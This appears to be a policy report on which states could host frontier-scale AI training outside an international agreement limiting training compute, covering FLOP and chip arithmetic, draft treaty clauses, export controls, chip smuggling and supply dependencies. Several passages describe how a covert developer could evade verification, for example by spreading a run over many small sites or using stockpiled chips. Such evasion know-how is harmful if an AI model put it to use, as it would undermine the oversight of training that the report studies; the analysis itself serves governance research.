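# Which States Could Host Frontier-Scale AI Training Outside an International Agreement

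## What a frontier training run needs, and what being outside an agreement means

Training gives an artificial intelligence model its abilities. Engineers start with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and feed it text, images or practice problems. After each batch they change the weights slightly to improve the model's output, and they repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable models, known as frontier models.

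Some researchers and politicians want governments to limit how large these training runs may become, because they fear that much stronger models could help attackers build weapons or escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty for this purpose from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China made a deal with no enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Whether such a deal could last therefore depends partly on who else has the means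 to train a frontier model.

### Parties, outside states and havens

In this report, an agreement is a treaty or accord between states that limits how large or how advanced training runs may be. Its parties are the states it binds. An outside state has either never joined or has left. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so an outside state breaks no promise when a very large run takes place on its territory, though draft treaties do provide for pressure on such states, from export controls to sanctions. The host is the state where the chips are located. A haven is an outside state where someone carries out a run that the agreement forbids to its parties. A state can have the capacity to host such a run for years without becoming a haven, because someone must also want the run and pay for it.

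States that leave an agreement may matter as much as states that never join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on how such agreements might end, recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Other governments may dispute a withdrawal, so a state can consider itself outside an agreement while others consider it still bound. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

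A host state may also have little control over the chips on its land. The operator, which runs the data centre and controls access to it, is often a foreign company, as at the campus in Abu Dhabi where American firms are to use the chips. If the operator's home state is party to the agreement, that state can forbid the company to carry out the training run anywhere in the world.

In the base case, the United States, China and the supplier states are all parties. Supplier states are those whose firms design or make advanced AI chips, or the machines and memory those chips need: mainly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. In Finke's scenario, by contrast, the NATO members and China sign. Taken literally, his list leaves out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and with them much of the world's chip and memory production. The base case is more favorable to the agreement,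 because an outside state would have to get its chips without the consent of the countries that make nearly all of the advanced ones.

Two variants relax this assumption. If China stays outside, it would be the most capable outside state, with its own chip industry and frontier developers. Finke assumes that American models stay around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China could train the forbidden models itself or sell others the means to do so. If the United States stays outside, there is much less reason to look for a haven, because the leading developers are already based there. They would have no need to move, though they might still build abroad to find electricity.

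### No binding limit in late 2026

By the start of December 2026, no government had accepted a binding international cap on training. The nearest thing in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI), which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed in September. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire by a former negotiator at CFIUS, the American committee that screens foreign investment, examines the one-page text. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and they use the word "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards. The accord does not have the force of law, and no other state signed it.

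During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to open a channel for incidents. The American and Chinese wording, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

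Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed to keep a human involved in any major military decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule governs how AI is used, so a model of any size could satisfy it. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as their unfinished business.

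Washington has meanwhile tightened controls on hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* counts this step among the main strains on US-China relations. The measure restricts who can use the chips and does not limit the size of anyone's training runs.

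Most pressure for limits comes from within the United States and is directed at American law. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation. They include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor, and government authority to block models that testers judge unsafe. He said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in an essay for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*).

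Amodei still calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts his plan with a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI. Neither is law. If Congress passed either, it would bind developers under American jurisdiction and immediately raise the question of who trains elsewhere, which no treaty covers.

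### How to measure a run

Drafters of limits on AI training need a number that inspectors can check, so most choose the total arithmetic done in training. This is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. Every update to the model's weights takes an enormous number of them. The total does not depend on which chips did the work or how long they took, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. A frontier-scale run uses about as many FLOP as the largest run of its time.

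Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the size of a pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as "sometimes a proxy for risk". They would rather base permission on a developer's evidence that a model is safe, but they found that the field doesn't understand safety well enough for that. They add that governments may later need to count post-training, the refinement that follows, and the everyday running of models. Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same FLOP each year, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time. Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a cap below today's usual scale.

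### Chips, power, money and time

Suppose an outside state has 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The rated speed of each is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for training, and roughly twice that in coarser 8-bit arithmetic. The common yardstick is the older Nvidia H100, at about 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit format, which makes one GB300 worth 2.5 H100-equivalents. Real clusters fall well short of their rated speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another and because parts fail. At 35% of the rating:

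100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 8.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

The largest published estimate of training compute for any model as of 2025 is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the cluster's speed, a run of that size would take 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days.

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, it will grow tenfold in about seventeen months and reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2027. A cluster of 500,000 GB300s would need about 130 days to complete that run.

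The training time depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chips ran at 25% of their rated speed, the run would take 93 days instead of 66. Scher and colleagues assume 50% and 8-bit arithmetic in their cost estimates, which would let the same cluster finish in 23 days. None of these durations would deter a determined government, and the hard part is having the chips.

Counting cooling, networking and ordinary processors, a GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts of electricity, so 100,000 of them need about 200 megawatts (MW) and 500,000 need a gigawatt (GW), the output of a large nuclear reactor. Over 66 days the smaller cluster would use about 320 gigawatt-hours. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $32 million, a small fraction of the price of the hardware. A host therefore gains less from cheap power than from having enough power available soon and in one place.

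Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. At that price, the 100,000 GB300s, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, would cost close to $8 billion, and the gigawatt cluster would cost about $39 billion. These are rough upper estimates for the chips, since newer models do more work per dollar, but they leave out buildings, power plants and networks.

To estimate how quickly a state with money and permits could build the site, Finke cites two figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and the record for any frontier facility so far is about four months. He bases his four-month notice period on the second figure, so that the parties have time to respond if an outside state has just obtained enough chips and is starting to build.

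A cap would also make a slow training run more useful to a state outside the agreement. A state with only 20,000 GB300s would need about 330 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In an open race, the leaders would have scaled up fivefold by then, and the resulting model would be out of date. If the parties had stopped at a cap, the slow run would still produce a model they had agreed not to build. But an eleven-month run would give other governments more time to notice and react.

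The computing also does not have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart argue that a developer hiding from an agreement would probably spread the work over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Fifteen such sites with GB300s, each site drawing about 10 MW, could in principle reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 88 days, not counting losses from linking distant clusters. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that inspectors track chips from the factory onward and rely less on spotting large buildings.

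Skilled staff are the only requirement that can't be estimated with this arithmetic. A run needs engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working on a single task for months, and researchers who know which data and settings are worth the expense.

### How the cap changes the number of possible hosts

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They set these limits low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and setting the limit too high could cause irreversible harm. Some well-known models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

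A thousand H100s running at 35% of their rated speed perform 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ban threshold, in 33 days. They would cost about $31 million and draw less than 2 MW. Many universities and mid-sized companies could manage that, and so could almost any state that can get the chips. The draft treaty therefore caps unmonitored hardware at 16 H100-equivalents in one place, a limit that works only where inspectors can go. Sixteen H100s would need three weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and more than five years to reach the ban threshold.

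Governments have used the same unit to set higher thresholds for imposing duties, without forbidding anything. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows what a state outside the agreement would need to reach each level in 90 days, with chips running at 35% of their rated speed.

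| Training compute (FLOP) | What the number marks | H100s needed | GB300s needed | Power with GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 370 | 150 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk in EU law | 3,700 | 1,500 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting level in the revoked US order | 37,000 | 15,000 | 30 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest published estimate as of 2025 | 184,000 | 73,000 | 150 MW |
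| 5 × 10²⁷ | Rough level for the start of 2027 | 1.8 million | 730,000 | 1.5 GW |

Breaking a cap of 10²⁴ would not by itself put a state at the frontier. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, and a run with a quarter of its training compute would add little unless its designers had much better methods. A low cap therefore creates many possible violators, most of whom could do nothing very alarming at first, though better algorithms would make violations more dangerous each year.

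Finke assumes a much higher cap, roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. To exceed a cap that high, an outside state would need tens or hundreds of thousands of the newest chips and as much power as a city uses. Few states outside the base case could assemble that, and those few would have to get nearly all of the chips from companies in signatory countries.

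## Three views on whether training could move to an outside state

Writers on AI agreements draw different conclusions from that dependence on foreign chips. Some expect forbidden training to move to whichever state allows it. Others think the supplier states can prevent this by refusing to sell chips. Still others think smaller states hardly matter because only the United States or China could make a limit fail. These views overlap. For example, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, both warns about such havens and sets out a plan to keep chips from them.

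### The argument that havens are a real danger

A cap would leave developers with money, staff and hardware they could no longer use for their most ambitious work at home, and some would look for a country that allowed it. Belfield, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, compares a state that offered itself as a host to a tax haven. Such a state would take advantage of other states' restraint and so weaken their security, rules and competitiveness. He admits that his own remedy, restricting chip sales, would give people a reason to smuggle chips, build a separate supply chain or learn to train with less computing power.

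Governments could also gain by staying out. Most observers credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cite these cases. The draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. States that stayed out of an AI agreement would also have rivals that had promised not to advance. In the scenario behind Finke's four-month notice period, one such state gets enough chips to roughly match the leading signatories.

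The argument becomes more worrying as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, the 73,000 GB300s needed for a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 2,700 after three years, and about 300 after five, for a model of the same ability. A single invention can also bring a large reduction. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated 7.2 times, or about two years of ordinary progress.

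*AI breakout time*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, adds that existing models already help engineers build their successors. If governments pause only after models become very capable, a rogue developer starts with better tools and has less left to do. Growth in hardware also shortens the catch-up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. The world's stock of compute keeps growing even if everyone obeys the pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, even if it starts equally far behind. The analysis covers two superpowers, but the same logic would apply to any outside state that kept receiving chips.

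A haven might also cause the agreement to collapse before anyone there finished training a dangerous model. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would be a likely trigger. A lawyer could object that parties who wrote clauses about outside states had foreseen this change, but a worried government could use an ordinary withdrawal clause instead.

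The comparison with tax havens is limited because a company can move its profits abroad with paperwork, whereas a frontier-scale run needs a large site full of chips that someone has to sell and ship. The threefold yearly gain also comes from a worldwide research effort. If parties banned much of that research, as Scher and colleagues want, a haven would have to make most further progress with its own people. Finke thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign, but he tests whether his proposal would survive if some stayed out.

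### What draft treaties would do about outside states

Under Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the treaty, so the treaty's inspection agency would normally refuse permission. Parties would also need the agency's permission to sell outsiders any other chip of the 28-nanometre generation or finer. Read literally, that includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. This rule would make staying outside very expensive for a modern economy, and chip sellers would strongly oppose it.

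These bans apply to new sales. The draft requires parties to count and consolidate the chips in their own territory within 120 days, but it has no equivalent procedure for chips that an outside state already has when the treaty takes effect. A state that stocked up beforehand would keep its chips unless other governments used pressure or force.

There is also no clause on customers in outside states who rent chips over the internet. But parties must let the agency monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, whoever the customer is, so an outside developer would find it hard to hide a forbidden run in a party's data centre. Rented access for permitted uses could give states a reason to cooperate, and Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure among the possible rewards for joining. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain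 AI, outlines a regime in which people could keep running existing models. New chips would go only to monitored data centres, so a state that refused monitoring would get no new chips.

Other articles of the draft cover money, skills and information. Article VIII forbids parties to fund, host, teach or supply research that the agency bans, which would cover an investor in a party state who wanted to pay for such work in a haven. Article X encourages, but does not require, parties to help detect dangerous activity in outside states. It also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An engineer who reported a secret run in a haven would probably qualify, because the clause covers any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction as well as violations by parties.

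If all this failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, on credible evidence that it was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, governments would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, or seize the chips or destroy them by military force. They would have to publish their reasons and stop once the threat ended, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

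Those promises would bind only the parties. The draft rests the use of force on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A haven would surely answer that training a model is not an armed attack, and the threat would carry much less weight against a state with nuclear weapons. The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration. Scher and colleagues are vaguer about what would follow diplomacy and sanctions, referring to "other means" of disrupting a project.

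The draft is especially strict about states that leave. A party must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Finke's four months only create a delay, while the draft's notice period is meant to disarm the departing state. A government that wanted to leave to train a model would have a strong reason to ignore these requirements.

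### The argument that suppliers can keep chips from a haven

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the NPT. Article III of that treaty allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Belfield's version, an International AI Agency would set safety and security rules, and participating states would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not comply. A state could regain access by complying.

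He thinks this would work because a handful of firms in the supplier states control the supply, so only a small group has to agree. Those governments would have reason to take part, since a haven could undercut their regulation or release an unsafe model that harmed them. Buyers would want to keep their access to chips. Stockpiling would not help for long, because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, and a developer has to keep buying new ones to compete.

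Belfield would build the system in four stages. Chipmakers and large buyers would first record every transfer of an advanced chip in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. Auditors would then trace who was responsible for each chip and randomly check that it had not disappeared. In the third stage, manufacturers would add features to the chips. One would test location by timing a chip's reply to a coded message, and another would require a regularly renewed certificate, without which the chip would slow down or stop. States would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the fourth stage. The controls would cover less than one in 400,000 of all chips, far fewer than the 28-nanometre rule would catch.

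The stockpiling claim is the weakest part when applied to a cap. Old chips lose their value in a race, but a haven could still use them to cross a fixed limit slowly. The reward for joining is also smaller than in Belfield's plan, which allows a compliant state to do frontier training. Under a cap, the state would receive chips but could not use them for the largest runs.

Belfield himself notes that critics could call the agreement as unfair as the NPT, which divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He thinks large buyers without effective rules of their own, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent the conditions. When he wrote in 2024, most assessments were that smuggling was small in scale and that a home-grown Chinese supply chain was years or decades away. He adds that the scheme would be much less attractive if making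 models larger stopped improving them or if developers learned to train well with far less computing power.

In a working paper from early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The new chips would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires, and designers could also limit them to approved models. Governments would retire the older chips as the new ones became plentiful. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in an essay that Mint carried in English and the Mexican newspaper Vanguardia in Spanish, as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They believe the pause could last a decade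 or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Ending production of training chips would change an outside state's position more than export controls do. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, officials must decide which buyers to trust, and a smuggler can profit from their mistakes. If nobody makes training chips, an outside state can only look for old ones. Fithian, a statistician, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that "a handful of governments really can choke off and govern the supply". He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. If those were GB300s running at 35% of their rated speed, the run used at least 0.9 to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly two or three times the largest published estimate as of 2025.

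The pause then depends on finding the chips that already exist. Fithian expects to locate most of them through paperwork, because American companies report expensive computers to claim tax deductions. This would not work in an outside state whose government wanted to hide the chips. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census, and that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly.

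Secret factories are a more distant problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, considers a halt to all new chip production feasible. Nobody could build a covert factory for frontier chips today, because they are too large and complex. As training becomes more efficient, however, governments would have to control smaller amounts of compute, and simpler chips from a simpler factory would be enough to break the rules. The optimists about supply and the people who fear havens therefore disagree mainly about how much time this trend leaves.

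### The argument that only Washington and Beijing matter

Much of the work on pauses considers only two countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* analyzes a leader and a follower, and the hardwired pause assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can check on the other. Holliday, a philosopher, hopes that other states would join, but the authors did not study a plan without the two powers. Scher and colleagues propose an institution whose governing council at first includes only the United States and China. They expect the two together to attract nearly every other state and to be able to suppress development in the rest.

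This approach has much in its favour. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, and either country is far harder to coerce than a smaller state. Fithian says the supplier states could slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree. He also says that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI. If China is that far behind despite having its own chip industry and frontier developers, most smaller states could catch up only if a foreign company built the capacity for them.

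Foreign help usually comes from one side, either the United States or China. A buyer of Nvidia chips may need a US export licence, which is government permission to sell a controlled chip abroad. The American measure of November against Chinese use of such chips in third countries is an attempt to keep the two spheres apart. China has meanwhile promoted its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in Shanghai in 2025 and which was established in July 2026. Membership is weak evidence that a state belongs to a Chinese bloc, since a government can join and still fill its data centres with American chips.

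People who hold this view worry that one of the two leaders will refuse to join. Trump dismissed the warnings about AI in September and said the United States had to keep improving its capabilities to stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). If the United States stayed out, its partners in the Gulf or Asia could host very large runs at branches of American companies without being seen as rogue states.

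ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful about one-sided restraint. It estimates that Chinese companies, now about six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already tested, and train on similar data more cheaply, so they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. A smaller state would probably depend on such borrowing even more, which makes it harder to imagine one overtaking a frozen frontier. Borrowing would still help it approach the frontier, and if the agreement set a low cap, that might be enough to exceed it.

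The history of the NPT gives some reason to doubt that two sponsors can get every other state to go along. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the treaty, yet Pakistan and Israel, both American partners, acquired nuclear weapons outside it. A superpower may tolerate what a partner does because it values the partnership for other reasons. The argument is also much weaker for a cap as low as the drafts propose than for a high one, because a government could exceed a low cap without any superpower's backing if controls were at all leaky.

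### Five questions that evidence can answer

Much of the disagreement is about facts specific to particular states. One is whether a state's chips would keep working after supplier states stopped sales, spare parts, software and support. If they would, refusing to sell new chips does little against a host that already has enough for a slow training run. Whether the chips would last through that run depends on failure rates, stocks of spares, software terms and any remote locks in the hardware.

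Belfield's plan assumes that buyers refused chips by the United States and its allies cannot get them elsewhere, while the claim that other states have to choose between two blocs assumes that China can supply them. Researchers can at least estimate how many chips Chinese factories can spare for export, how well those chips train large models, and how many controlled chips smugglers move.

A candidate state might not control what it hosts, because a foreign operator may be able to lock it out. The risk depends partly on the contracts, the conditions in the export licences, the nationality of the people with administrator access, and what the host could do if it seized the building.

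A haven would need skilled researchers, and estimates of how many people matter vary widely. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to frontier research. David Luan, who led Amazon's research lab for general AI, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. If he is right, a haven might need to recruit only a few dozen of them, but governments would also find it easier to watch such a small group.

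A candidate state might not want to host the training. Its rulers might hope for prestige, military power or income from foreign developers, but they would have to weigh these against the loss of future chips and trade and, under the harsher drafts, the risk that another country would destroy the data centre. Their past conduct under sanctions and export controls, and their existing commitments to Washington or Beijing, are better evidence of how they would choose than their speeches about AI.

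## Whether a host could keep training after its suppliers withdrew

If the supplier states cut off an outside state, its government would still have the chips already on its territory. It might not be able to use them, though, because a company from one foreign country may own them while a company from another holds the passwords.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who runs them

Different governments can have power over a data centre through its location, owner and operator. The host state controls the police, the land and the electricity supply. The owner's home state can order the owner to sell the chips or ship them elsewhere, though it may need the host's help to enforce the order. The operator's home state can make the operator lock users out remotely.

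Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that summarises Epoch's data, gives 60 to 63% for each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

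Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. The remaining 24% or so includes other American firms, such as xAI, so companies from all the other possible host states together own less than 24%.

Counting chips by operator is much harder. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate estimate of how much compute the leading developers use, but when a developer rents chips, the cloud company usually runs the machines. The user may also be in a different country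 from the machines. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply is in data centres abroad.

Epoch AI bases its location figures on customs records and data on domestic production. For ownership, it estimates how many chips each designer has sold, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. Both methods have trouble counting chips that change hands secretly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* tentatively attributes the difference to smuggling. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025.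 The ownership data leave these chips out, which may explain part of the gap between China's 10% share by location and its 5% share by ownership.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect unit, because Epoch AI calculates them from a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is a poor guide to its memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of Nvidia's H20, which counts as a small fraction of an H100 but may be better at running finished models. Researchers can avoid customs data by listing known clusters one by one, as in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but they miss any that governments and companies hide. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds.

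Epoch estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total, which implies around 20 million worldwide. Eighteen percent of that is 3.6 million, enough for fourteen clusters of 100,000 GB300s. This calculation combines figures from different dates, and those chips are spread across many countries and owners. Still, it suggests that the hardware for a prohibited training run already exists outside the United States and China.

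### What a host depends on

Nvidia designs the GB300 in California. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processor with lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon using light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type. Virtually all leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, according to Lawfare. TSMC also packages the processor, joining it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type made mostly in South Korea. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks advanced wafers, packaging and this memory as the main constraints on how many AI chips the industry can make.

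A host that already has a working cluster does not need any of these companies until something breaks. The memory is inside the same package as the processor, so a technician cannot simply replace a bad memory stack, and a serious fault usually means losing the whole chip. The cluster also has thousands of switches, optical links, circuit boards, power supplies and pumps. Its software includes drivers, Nvidia's CUDA programming tools and firmware (code stored in the hardware).

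Some of these parts come from China. *Chained to China* (USCC, 2025), a report by a commission that advises Congress, estimates that China makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards. According to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, China also accounts for more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, and about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking. If China were a party to the agreement, as in the base case, a host would lose these sources along with Nvidia and TSMC. If China stayed out, it could keep supplying a host with boards, cables and cooling equipment, even if it had few advanced chips to spare.

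Gas turbine makers are also among the suppliers on which AI depends, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. A host that generates its own electricity for a cluster may need foreign turbine parts long before the chips wear out.

### What American export licences cover now

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and set licensing conditions for chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, formally repealed most of it only in November 2026.

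In between, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company anywhere if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on China in January, when officials began to consider applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming they would refuse. The United Arab Emirates got its own rule in July.

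The November rule, in force since the 19th, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list. In those five countries, buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report shipments monthly. Most states are still not on the list, so buyers there can import chips without a licence unless they or their customers are from an embargoed country.

The larger change is that anyone who supplies a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will give companies from embargoed countries or Macau more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. Running at 35% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take 44 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. American officials therefore already regulate access to compute at the scale of a very low cap, but only for customers from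 these places.

The rule also applies after the sale. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use now counts as a transfer, so an operator that had no part in importing the chips may need a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that this can affect chips already installed abroad. Washington could adapt this approach to enforce a cap by making any training run above the limit a prohibited use. Washington also kept the worldwide scope of another rule that extends American controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

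The legal basis is in some doubt. BIS used to advise that its export rules didn't cover sales of computing time, and it supported a bill that would let it regulate them, which Congress has not passed. Enforcement is uncertain too. The bureau's announcement (BIS 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The November rule also removed the export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights.

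Existing data centres that continue to serve the affected customers without obtaining a licence within 90 days "face future export restrictions". This penalty shows the limits of licensing, since it would do little to deter a haven that had already lost its suppliers.

### What would stop, and when

New sales would stop on the first day. In November, BIS gave shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive, and parties to an agreement might allow less time. Developers in the host state who rented chips abroad would lose access at once, since the cloud company only has to close their accounts. Help desk support, visits by the manufacturers' engineers and warranty replacements would also end.

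If a cut-off is announced in advance, a host could lose some suppliers weeks before the deadline, because companies may act before the law requires it. After American officials expressed concern, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, before the new rule existed. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung then began to pause some shipments to Chinese customers.

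The installed chips would probably keep running. Ordinary Nvidia drivers do not need the manufacturer's permission each day, and anyone can download PyTorch, a widely used training program. Belfield's proposed certificates, which a chip would have to renew regularly, would change this, but only for chips built with the feature.

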